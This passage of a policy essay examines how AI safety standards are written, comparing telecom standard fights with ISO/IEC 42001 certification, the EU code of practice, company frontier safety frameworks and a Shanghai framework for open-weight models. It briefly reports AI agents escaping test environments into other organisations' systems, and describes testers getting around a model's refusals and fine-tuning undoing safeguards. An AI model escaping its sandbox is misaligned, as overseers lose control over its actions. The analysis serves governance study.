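Having companies that could build the technology made a great difference. Founder's WAPI access points were too expensive to produce, but Huawei could answer doubts about polar codes with field trials and its own chip company. According to Xu, in *Huawei's Eric Xu*, Huawei had launched a 5G system with polar codes, developed jointly with Vodafone, by February 2018. More than 100 of Huawei's scientists and engineers later received awards for their work on standards and basic research, which gives some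 idea of the staff required.

Allies abroad also mattered. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone buy network equipment, so their support suggested that customers outside China would accept polar codes. WAPI received eight votes in 2006, but no major foreign company wanted to use it.

A large home market helped less than the Chinese and Indian governments might have hoped. China's market was big enough to make Intel negotiate but not to make it accept the Chinese standard. Gao concludes that the Chinese government could use the market to tempt foreign manufacturers but had limited power where the WTO and ISO set the rules. India probably got more from its market because it asked for less. Manufacturers wanted to sell to a billion subscribers without making a special chip, and accepting two small changes was a cheap way to do that. GSA called the result a compromise and congratulated the Indian government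 on driving it.

The ITU recognized 5Gi, but no operator adopted the standard as a result. The recognition may still have given India something to trade in its talks with 3GPP. Formal approval may also have had little practical effect for the surveillance texts that Chinese companies got through the ITU.

### Standards that connect devices and standards that set conduct

Telecom standards let devices from different manufacturers work together, and each additional user makes a network more valuable to the others. This network effect is why WAPI could not survive alongside Wi-Fi, even after China made phone manufacturers include it.

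AI safety standards mostly have no such effect. Suppose Kenya requires hospitals to test chatbots for dangerous medical advice in Swahili, and no other country does. The chatbots will work as well as before, and the hospitals can still connect to everyone else. Kenya pays for the tests, and perhaps a higher price for the chatbots, but the rule protects patients from the first day. A country that loses a ballot on a safety standard can therefore still apply its own standard at home, as China does with its labelling rule for AI-generated content. WTO rules are also less of an obstacle than they were for WAPI, because much AI reaches users as a service.

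However, winning a ballot on an AI standard achieves less than winning one in telecom. Once 3GPP had chosen polar codes, no inspector had to check that phones used them, because a phone without them would not work. A developer that ignores an ISO/IEC standard on AI risk still has a working product, and its customers may never notice. A non-Western state that gets its text into an AI standard must therefore still persuade other governments to require it.

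Diverging from a shared standard also harms different people in AI than in telecom. When China went its own way on Wi-Fi, it mostly hurt Chinese users and manufacturers. A country that adopts a strict AI safety standard alone can protect its people from the systems sold to them, but not from a model that somebody abroad uses to attack its hospitals or design a pathogen. To guard against those dangers, it also needs strict rules in the countries where developers build the most capable models, and its home market gives it only limited leverage over them.

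Patents matter much less for AI safety standards. A standard that requires a company to name a responsible manager and keep records of its decisions contains no invention to license. Companies take part chiefly to keep the requirements close to what they already do, which favours large companies in rich countries. Royalties helped to justify Huawei's years of work on polar codes, but an Indian or Nigerian company can't expect any from a clause on human oversight. So a government that wants such a clause will probably have to pay for an expert to work on it.

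Some AI standards do resemble telecom standards. The hidden labels that China requires in AI-generated files are far more useful if platforms in other countries can read them. AI agents from different companies also need common ways to identify each other and exchange requests. In both areas, a minority standard could fail as WAPI did, and a company might well own patents on the winning method. States that want to influence these standards have reason to start before one format has hundreds of millions of users.

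### Lessons that carry over

Openness probably matters as much for safety tests as it did for wireless security. WAPI lost votes because other countries could not examine the cipher. Developers of safety tests have good reason to keep the questions secret, because a model can do well on questions it has seen in training. But a country that proposes a secret test as an international standard will face the same suspicion China faced in 2006. It could publish the method and a sample of questions, and let a trusted laboratory in each country hold the rest.

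Working technology matters for AI standards, as it did for telecom. Singapore backed its proposal for testing generative AI with open-source tools. A state without such tools could still bring evidence, such as results showing how often a widely sold model answers dangerous requests in Hausa.

Intel and the Wi-Fi Alliance pressured China by threatening to withhold their products, and an AI company could do the same to a government whose safety tests it dislikes. China and India have domestic developers and many users, so they could resist such a threat more easily than Ghana or Peru. Smaller states would be safer adopting a common rule as a region, because a company would lose more revenue by withdrawing.

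India's experience with 5Gi may be the most useful precedent for countries with few experts. TSDSI found a specific gap in a standard everyone already used, proposed a small change to fill it, and showed with measurements that the change worked. A similar addition to SC 42's series on testing might require developers to repeat safety tests in each language a product supports. It would add a page or two to a document others are already writing, so a handful of specialists could do the work. Delegates from India's LITD 30, for example, would need to propose it while the drafts are still with the working group, and find at least a few other countries willing to argue for it.

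## ISO/IEC 42001: what certification requires and whether it limits frontier risk

SC 42 has published dozens of documents, but ISO/IEC 42001 is the one that companies advertise. India, Singapore and China have adopted it as a national standard, and Alibaba Cloud, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold certificates. The standard requires an organisation to decide for itself how much AI risk it will accept, record the decision and act on it. A developer could find that its new model helps people make biological weapons, release it with a manager's approval, and still meet the standard.

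### From scope to correction

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001, from a one-person business to a ministry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text unchanged. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, and Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants wants a certificate.

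Under clause 4, the company works out its role (it develops and sells a system that others use), identifies who has a stake in the system, and decides which of their requirements it will address. It then sets the scope of its AI management system, meaning the activities and products covered. It could include the ranking software and leave out an experimental tool that scores interviews. Climate change is the only specific issue that clause 4 requires every organisation to consider, and it is there because ISO puts the same sentence in all its management standards.

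Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources, and make someone responsible for meeting the standard and reporting on performance. If the scope covers only one part of the company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so it need not include the chief executive.

Clause 6 matters most for safety. It requires a company to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the standard gives no numerical limits. One company could accept hiring software whose shortlisting rate for men is up to 5 percentage points higher than for women, while a competitor could accept 15 points. Either limit would count as a criterion under the standard, though discrimination law might forbid both.

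Next, the company assesses its risks by estimating their consequences for itself, individuals and society and, "where applicable", their likelihood. Its method should give consistent results when repeated. The company compares the results with its criteria and chooses how to treat the risks that need it. Some risk usually remains, and a designated manager has to accept it and approve the treatment plan.

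The company also has to carry out an impact assessment of how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society. It has to document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but does not have to publish it or show it to job applicants.

Clauses 7 and 8 cover how the company carries out these plans. It needs competent staff and orderly records, and it has to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. If a safeguard doesn't work, the company has to review it and update the plan.

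Clause 9 requires internal audits and regular reviews by top management. Under clause 10, a company that fails to meet a requirement has to correct the failure, deal with the consequences, and consider whether it needs to remove the cause.

### The 38 controls and the right to leave them out

| Area of Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy and review it |
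| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing and people behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define tests, plan deployment, monitor the system |
| Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
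| Use of AI | 3 | Use a system as its documentation intends |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls its risks call for, checks them against the annex for omissions, and can add its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. An organisation can leave out a control if its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. An auditor who disagrees would mainly have to show that the exclusion contradicts that assessment.

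Most of the controls concern policies, processes, records and information. Three also set conditions: data must meet quality requirements, a system must meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, and people must use it as intended. The organisation or its supplier defines each condition. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* accurately notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Perhaps the closest thing to a fixed technical minimum is the requirement that a system log events at least while it is in use.

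Annex B gives more detailed guidance on each control. For example, it recommends that staff be able to report concerns anonymously and without reprisals, and that developers consider acceptable error rates when they plan their tests. Organisations have to consider this guidance but need not follow it or explain why they have not.

### How an auditor checks

Organisations seeking certification hire a certification body, because ISO does not certify anyone. A national accreditation body can vouch for the certifier's competence. The auditors normally study the organisation's documents first, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether practice matches. If they find a serious failure, the organisation has to correct it to get or keep its certificate. Certificates run for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*.

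Auditors look at samples, so they can miss things. EY CertifyPoint stated on Google's 2022 information security certificate (ISO/IEC 27001) that, because of the limits of sampling, the certificate offered no assurance about the organisation's performance. Audits of AI management systems also rely on samples.

Until 2025, certifiers had only ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 added AI-specific rules that year, mainly on what an audit team has to know about AI and how much time it needs. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unsigned guide, argues that certification became credible only once ISO/IEC 42006 was in place. That may be too harsh on accredited certifiers, but several of the best-known AI companies had already been certified by then.

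ISO/IEC 42006 should make audits more reliable. But better-trained auditors still have to measure a company against its own risk criteria, so the new standard does little to make ISO/IEC 42001 stricter.

### Which AI developers hold certificates

Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, was among the first companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The China Quality Certification Centre's *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024) describes the certificate as the world's first from IQNET, an international network of certifiers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its own three months later. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's first certificate, and Anthropic (2025) followed in January.

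| Company | First certificate | What the company lists as covered |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | August 2024 | Its AI management system |
| Amazon | November 2024 | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; later also Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
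| IBM | 2025 | Granite language models |

OpenAI's own pages list no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) covers security and privacy audits, and its *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards on the same subjects. But an outside tracker, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, recorded one in June 2026, so OpenAI may hold a certificate that these pages leave out.

Most of the companies in the table describe the scope of their certificates by product, and that scope can be narrower than the certificate's name suggests. For instance, AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers, but not how each developer trained its model. ServiceNow, a business software company, says in a footnote that its certificate "is limited to" the management system that supports its AI products.

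Anthropic presented its certificate as independent validation that it has a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate" risks. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the certificate's scope, although Anthropic makes the certificate available through its trust portal. The entry in the table comes from an Anthropic help page that lists its credentials for commercial products. These pages do not make clear whether the audited system covers the training and testing of unreleased models, where a developer would first find a dangerous capability.

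IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system behind its Granite models. This is closer to what frontier safety would need, because it applies to the company that builds the models, and customers can download Granite and run it outside any IBM product.

AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Microsoft's Copilot had no failures and no suggested improvements for the second audit in a row, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Both companies may well manage AI carefully. But a company that writes its own criteria and prepares for the auditor's visit should usually pass, so a clean audit is weak evidence that its products are safe.

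### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a certified developer tests a new model before release. The model gives someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology real help towards making a weapon. It refuses most dangerous requests, but testers get around the refusals in one attempt in twenty.

| Step | What the developer has to do | What an auditor could fault |
|---|---|---|
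| Scope (4.3) | Establish whether its management system covers the model | Leaving out a model that the written scope includes |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4, 8.4) | Consider foreseeable misuse and document the result | Ignoring what its testers found |
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Having no criteria |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2) | Estimate consequences and compare them with the criteria | Judging this model by a looser method than the last one |
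| Treatment (6.1.3, 8.3) | Choose safeguards and have a manager accept the remaining risk | Missing approval, or safeguards that nobody checked |
| Deployment (A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5) | Define tests and meet its own release requirements | Releasing a model that failed them |
| After release (9.1, 10.2, A.8.4) | Monitor the system, correct failures, follow a plan for telling users about incidents | Taking no action on reports of misuse |

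If the certification's scope covers only a chat product, the auditor has little reason to examine a model that the developer is still testing. The developer would have to do a new risk assessment when it proposed adding the model to the product, since that is a significant change.

Once the model is in scope, the developer has to assess the misuse risk against its own criteria, because its testers have shown that the misuse is foreseeable. Suppose the criteria rule out anything with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people, and the developer's experts put the chance at 1 in 2,000. The risk is then acceptable under the criteria, although on that estimate the model would cause an average of 50 deaths a year. The standard does not prohibit this.

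An auditor can ask how the experts reached 1 in 2,000. The standard calls for a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results", and nobody has a well-tested way to estimate such a probability, so a determined auditor could fault the developer. But the same objection applies to any estimate, including a much more cautious one, and the developer could respond by using broad categories such as "low" and "high".

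If the experts had said 1 in 500, the developer would have to act, for example by adding a filter, offering the model only to vetted customers, or holding it back. It could also loosen its risk criteria. The standard requires companies to plan changes to the management system, and an auditor would probably question one made a week before launch, but no clause forbids a company from accepting more risk than before.

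A developer's own written commitments limit it more than the standard's other requirements do. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer's risk assessment to be consistent with its AI policy. If the company promises in that policy not to release a model with a specified capability, an auditor can object to a release that breaks the promise. Some developers have made such promises in their frontier safety frameworks, but a company can meet the standard without one.

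The release requirements give an auditor the most direct grounds to fault the decision to launch. If the developer had required that testers get around the refusals in no more than one attempt in a hundred, the model would fail by a wide margin, and releasing it anyway would breach control A.6.2.5. A developer that never set a number could not breach the control in this way. The guidance on tests also suggests that an organisation that misses its targets reconsider its performance requirements, among other things, so it could respond by lowering the target.

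Even after a serious breach, a certifier can only suspend or withdraw the certificate, not stop a model's launch. Audits happen once a year, so a model released a month after one audit could be in use for eleven months before the next.

No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to withhold the model. The developer would have to withhold it only if its own criteria or policy, a contract or a law required that. The standard itself does not require the developer to warn a government either, but the developer must plan how to tell users about incidents and identify what it is already obliged to report to others.

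### Why the European Commission turned it down

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard under Article 17 of the AI Act because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and requires an organisation to look for risks that "aid or prevent" its AI objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For the recruitment company, losing a customer to a faster competitor is a risk under the first definition but not the second. Unfairly rejecting applicants is a risk under both, but under the first the company has to divide its attention between that and commercial problems.

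ISO and IEC define risk differently in different documents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, covers opportunities as well as dangers, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, deals with harm. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 allows organisations to use the Guide 51 definition. A company can therefore base its management system on harm, but the certificate does not show whether it has.

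The second difference is the management system's purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", while Article 17 is meant to ensure that a provider complies with the Act. Under Article 17, a provider can't exclude a high-risk AI system from its quality management on the grounds that the system is new or inconvenient.

ISO/IEC 42001 would probably also have had trouble meeting the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. The checklist calls for reproducible tests and for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no tests and deliberately leaves many choices to the organisation. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources, which fits poorly with any management standard. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17.

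European standards bodies have nevertheless adopted ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a Slovenian edition as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The "EN" marks it as a European standard, but the standard brings no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it. Customers could easily assume that any European standard carries this presumption, and a supplier might not correct them.

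The Commission's ruling was about high-risk systems such as recruitment software, but a similar mismatch affects frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues say that ISO/IEC 42001 and SC 42's guidance on risk management primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines its risks according to a system's domain and intended use. That works for software that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the one most relevant to frontier risk is one the developer never intended. The impact assessment covers foreseeable misuse, which helps, but a developer can't foresee the misuse of a dangerous capability without first looking for that capability, and no control requires it to look.

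### The case for the standard

Supporters can reasonably answer that a standard for every kind of organisation can't contain a limit on biological weapons, and that it is still useful without one. In the example, the developer had to write down the test result, the estimate of 1 in 2,000 and the name or role of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Investigators or a court could consult this record after an attack. Without a management system, the developer could have made the same decision in a hurried meeting and kept no record. A manager who has to sign may also be more careful than a committee in which nobody does.

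The controls also give employees a way to object. A safety researcher who thinks 1 in 2,000 is far too low can use the reporting process, and an auditor can check that the process exists and works. If the company follows the guidance, the researcher can stay anonymous.

Customers press companies to get certified. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use Copilot's certificate when they seek certification themselves, so one company's certificate makes the next one's cheaper. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*, Mark Thirlwell of BSI notes that the standard shares its high-level structure with other management standards. A company that already has an information-security certificate can reuse much of its system. This makes wide adoption plausible, which it would not be for a tougher standard that companies had to meet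 from scratch.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also not unusually lax, since the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation as well. NIST has mapped its framework to the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, matching its own passage on an organisation's "risk tolerance" with the standard's clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment.

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is probably that a government can build on it. A certified developer already has an inventory of systems, a responsible manager and several years of risk assessments. If a law later set a limit, an inspector could start by checking those records.

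### Evidence from older management standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether it changes what companies do. ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on the environment, are better tested. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both regulate how an organisation runs its processes but let it set its own targets.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Certification was more clearly associated with business success than with safety, although ISO 9001 is not designed to prevent injuries.

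Some of that growth may come from the certificate itself. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, found that American factories grew faster after certification and that better operations did not explain the faster growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This fits the idea that customers reward certificates, but it also means that a company can benefit from certification without improving much.

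ISO 14001 has a better record on the harm it is meant to reduce. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's past emissions and compliance record. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so this is evidence that a management standard can change conduct.

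Selection is the main weakness in all three studies. Companies apply for a certificate when they expect to pass, and well-run companies are more likely to apply. Researchers can match companies by size, industry or past pollution, but they can't easily observe how competent or conscientious the managers are. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to test, and nobody has assigned certificates at random.

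In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, much as companies choose and pay ISO certifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random, with payment from a central fund and spot checks on the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

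In Gujarat, the law limited emissions and instruments could measure them, so auditors reported a number that they could falsify. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no such limit or instrument for the risk of a biological attack, so paying auditors independently of the company would help less. It would still remove one reason for an auditor to accept a weak justification. ISO/IEC 42006 makes certifiers more competent, but the company being audited still pays them.

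The American facilities also had to comply with the Clean Air Act. Their managers knew the legal limits, and regulators could fine facilities that exceeded them. ISO 14001 may have worked partly because it helped companies meet existing obligations. Pollution is also frequent, so a facility can see within months whether a new procedure works. A frontier developer might not learn that its safeguards were inadequate until they failed to prevent a rare attack.

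On this evidence, ISO/IEC 42001 will probably improve how companies handle common problems, such as biased output, poor data or unanswered complaints. It is much less likely to change a company's decision about releasing a dangerous model, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar one.

### Putting a limit where the standard leaves a blank

A government could set the criterion that the standard leaves open. For example, it could ban the release of any model that gives a non-expert substantial help with a biological weapon unless independent testers have tried and failed to get around the safeguards. A certified developer's AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a developer that broke the ban could lose its certificate as well as be fined. The ban would provide most of the protection, and the management system would make it easier to enforce.

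A state can do this without having helped write ISO/IEC 42001. India adopted the text unchanged but could still legislate its own criteria for AI in hospitals or hiring, because the standard allows for them. Such rules would not apply to models that developers release only abroad.

An early place on the drafting group would therefore have given India or Brazil less control over AI risk than the standard's prominence suggests. The costs of having no say are mostly commercial. If European buyers begin to expect a certificate, a start-up in Nairobi will have to pay for an audit of practices it largely chooses itself. A large developer can spread that cost over millions of customers.

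## Who writes the rules aimed at frontier AI

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Standards committees wrote very few of the documents that name severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and require or advise a developer to act when a model reaches a set level of ability.

| Document | Who drafted it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Each developer's own staff | Voluntary, unless a law makes the developer publish and follow one |
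| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission | Optional, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| NIST guidance on misuse and generative AI | A US government agency | Advice |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | An association of large developers | Advice |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary template |
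| AI Safety Governance Framework | China's TC260 | Not binding |

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

In a frontier safety framework, a developer commits in advance to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if tests find a certain dangerous capability. The American non-profit METR, which tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks late that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds that would trigger such measures, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The 16 included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) from Beijing.

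Few companies outside the West have published a frontier AI safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including a September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. Nine belong to American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American, and the others to Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, with none from China.

Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. By July 2026 the company had reached version 3.4, and in October Meta issued version 2.1 of its framework under a new title, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Frequent revision helps companies keep up with new capabilities, but it also lets them loosen commitments that become inconvenient.

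California has taken away some of that freedom. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They also have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes both laws. Neither law appears to set the thresholds, so a company that sets a lenient one and keeps to it has probably complied.

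American guidance has less force because developers can ignore it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its reports advise developers on how to choose thresholds. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among 12 risks. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute issued a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of powerful models.

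### The EU code of practice

The EU's code has more legal weight, although signing it is optional. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting in 2024 and 2025 and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, all from institutions in Europe or North America. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, and the model providers had separate workshops with the chairs.

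The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a framework with tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and the company estimates when its models might reach it. This gives the authorities some warning, which most earlier company frameworks did not.

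Signatories also agree to report incidents within two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, while others have to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list. A Chinese company that offers a powerful model in the EU still has the same legal duties, so officials are likely to use the code as the benchmark for judging how it meets them.

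Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

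Under Article 55 of the Act, developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard exists. European standards bodies could write that standard, which would move the drafting from independent chairs to a committee where companies and consultancies hold a large share of the seats.

The ideas in these texts have circulated among a fairly small group of people. METR's proposal shaped the company policies, and much of the EU code resembles those policies. METR (2025) then wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code and to a lesser extent on its own survey of company policies.

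### What company frameworks and ISO standards each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000 on general risk, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard deals with how an organisation runs its processes as a whole.

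| Stage | Company frameworks | ISO and IEC standards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Thresholds for named capabilities, rarely with reasons | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences, but no values |
| Finding risks | A fixed list of severe risks | A procedure for finding known and new risks, including the limits of current knowledge |
| Analysing them | Capability tests, with early signs that trigger deeper testing | Several methods combined into an estimate of the level of risk |
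| Deciding | Set options such as release, add safeguards or stop | Compare with the criteria, before and after safeguards |
| Oversight | Incident reporting and outside testing in some frameworks | Top management accountable, with a separate oversight body and enough resources |

The companies' main contribution is to say in advance what they will look for and what will happen if they find it. Anthropic, for example, runs an initial assessment of a model's capabilities, then a fuller one if the results warrant it. General risk standards rarely include such triggers. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, and risk standards rarely call for outside experts to stress-test a product.

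Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks seldom explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test score translates into a likelihood of harm. It is also unclear whether the same tier means the same amount of risk in different fields. Suppose a company's "high" tier for biology corresponds to a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and its "high" tier for cyberattacks to a 1-in-100 chance per year of one that kills 100. That is an average of ten deaths a year for biology and one for cyberattacks, but both would trigger the same level of response.

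Several companies also seem to count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's rule that a model is at the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Meta's model would not meet that test if a competitor's model already gave the same help. Holding back a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is freely available, but the baseline rises with every release. If each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the best existing one does, and every developer treats 10% as small, the likelihood nearly doubles after seven releases.

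The standards would require a developer to define and justify a baseline, but would not set a risk threshold. Aviation has a threshold of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because regulators chose it and could check it against decades of flight data. Frontier developers have no comparable record of attacks. Combining the two approaches would expose a weak threshold to criticism, but someone would still have to choose a better one.

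The comparison covers what companies had written by 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that internal papers may contain some of the missing reasoning. All 23 authors worked for Western institutions, and all five frameworks came from American companies, if Google DeepMind is counted as American. The comparison included no Chinese texts.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the same month the EU published its code, the state-backed non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is a voluntary template for any developer.

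It sets yellow lines and red lines. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and closer oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on release or further development. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which testers check with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. The wording is loose, since a good textbook also lowers barriers. The tests are also better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarizes another researcher's argument that a model that can't answer biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

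The laboratory also applied the framework to existing models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that in July 2025 no model crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas, most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks. The cyber result was soon out of date, because by 2026 frontier models were carrying out multi-step attacks on undefended test networks by themselves. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's analysis that February under the same title.

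A second version of the framework followed in July 2026, and in November Concordia AI and Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The companion is probably the most original contribution from outside the West. Western company frameworks rely heavily on controls that a developer keeps after launch, such as filters, user checks and the ability to cut off an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose those controls once the weights are public.

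They recommend that developers test what a well-equipped attacker could get out of the model after removing its safeguards, because testing only the released version would miss part of the danger. Such an attack may take little effort. Researchers needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to undo the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data is a more lasting safeguard, although a user can still give the model that information.

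The threshold for an open model should therefore be lower than for a closed one with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues set it by judging four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model in their yellow zone gets a restricted or staged release. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so it had an obvious interest in using its own release as the example.

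The four-factor judgement gives no number and no method for weighing one factor against another, a weakness the Oxford team also found in American frameworks. The last factor, resilience, varies by country. A model may be tolerable where DNA suppliers screen their orders and hospitals have good cybersecurity, but intolerable in a country without either, and anyone can download the weights in both. If resilience is to count, the limit should suit the least protected country, but no country with weak defences took part in the drafting. Those countries may gain most from open models, which local developers can adapt to languages that large companies neglect.

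### How far the Chinese and Western texts agree

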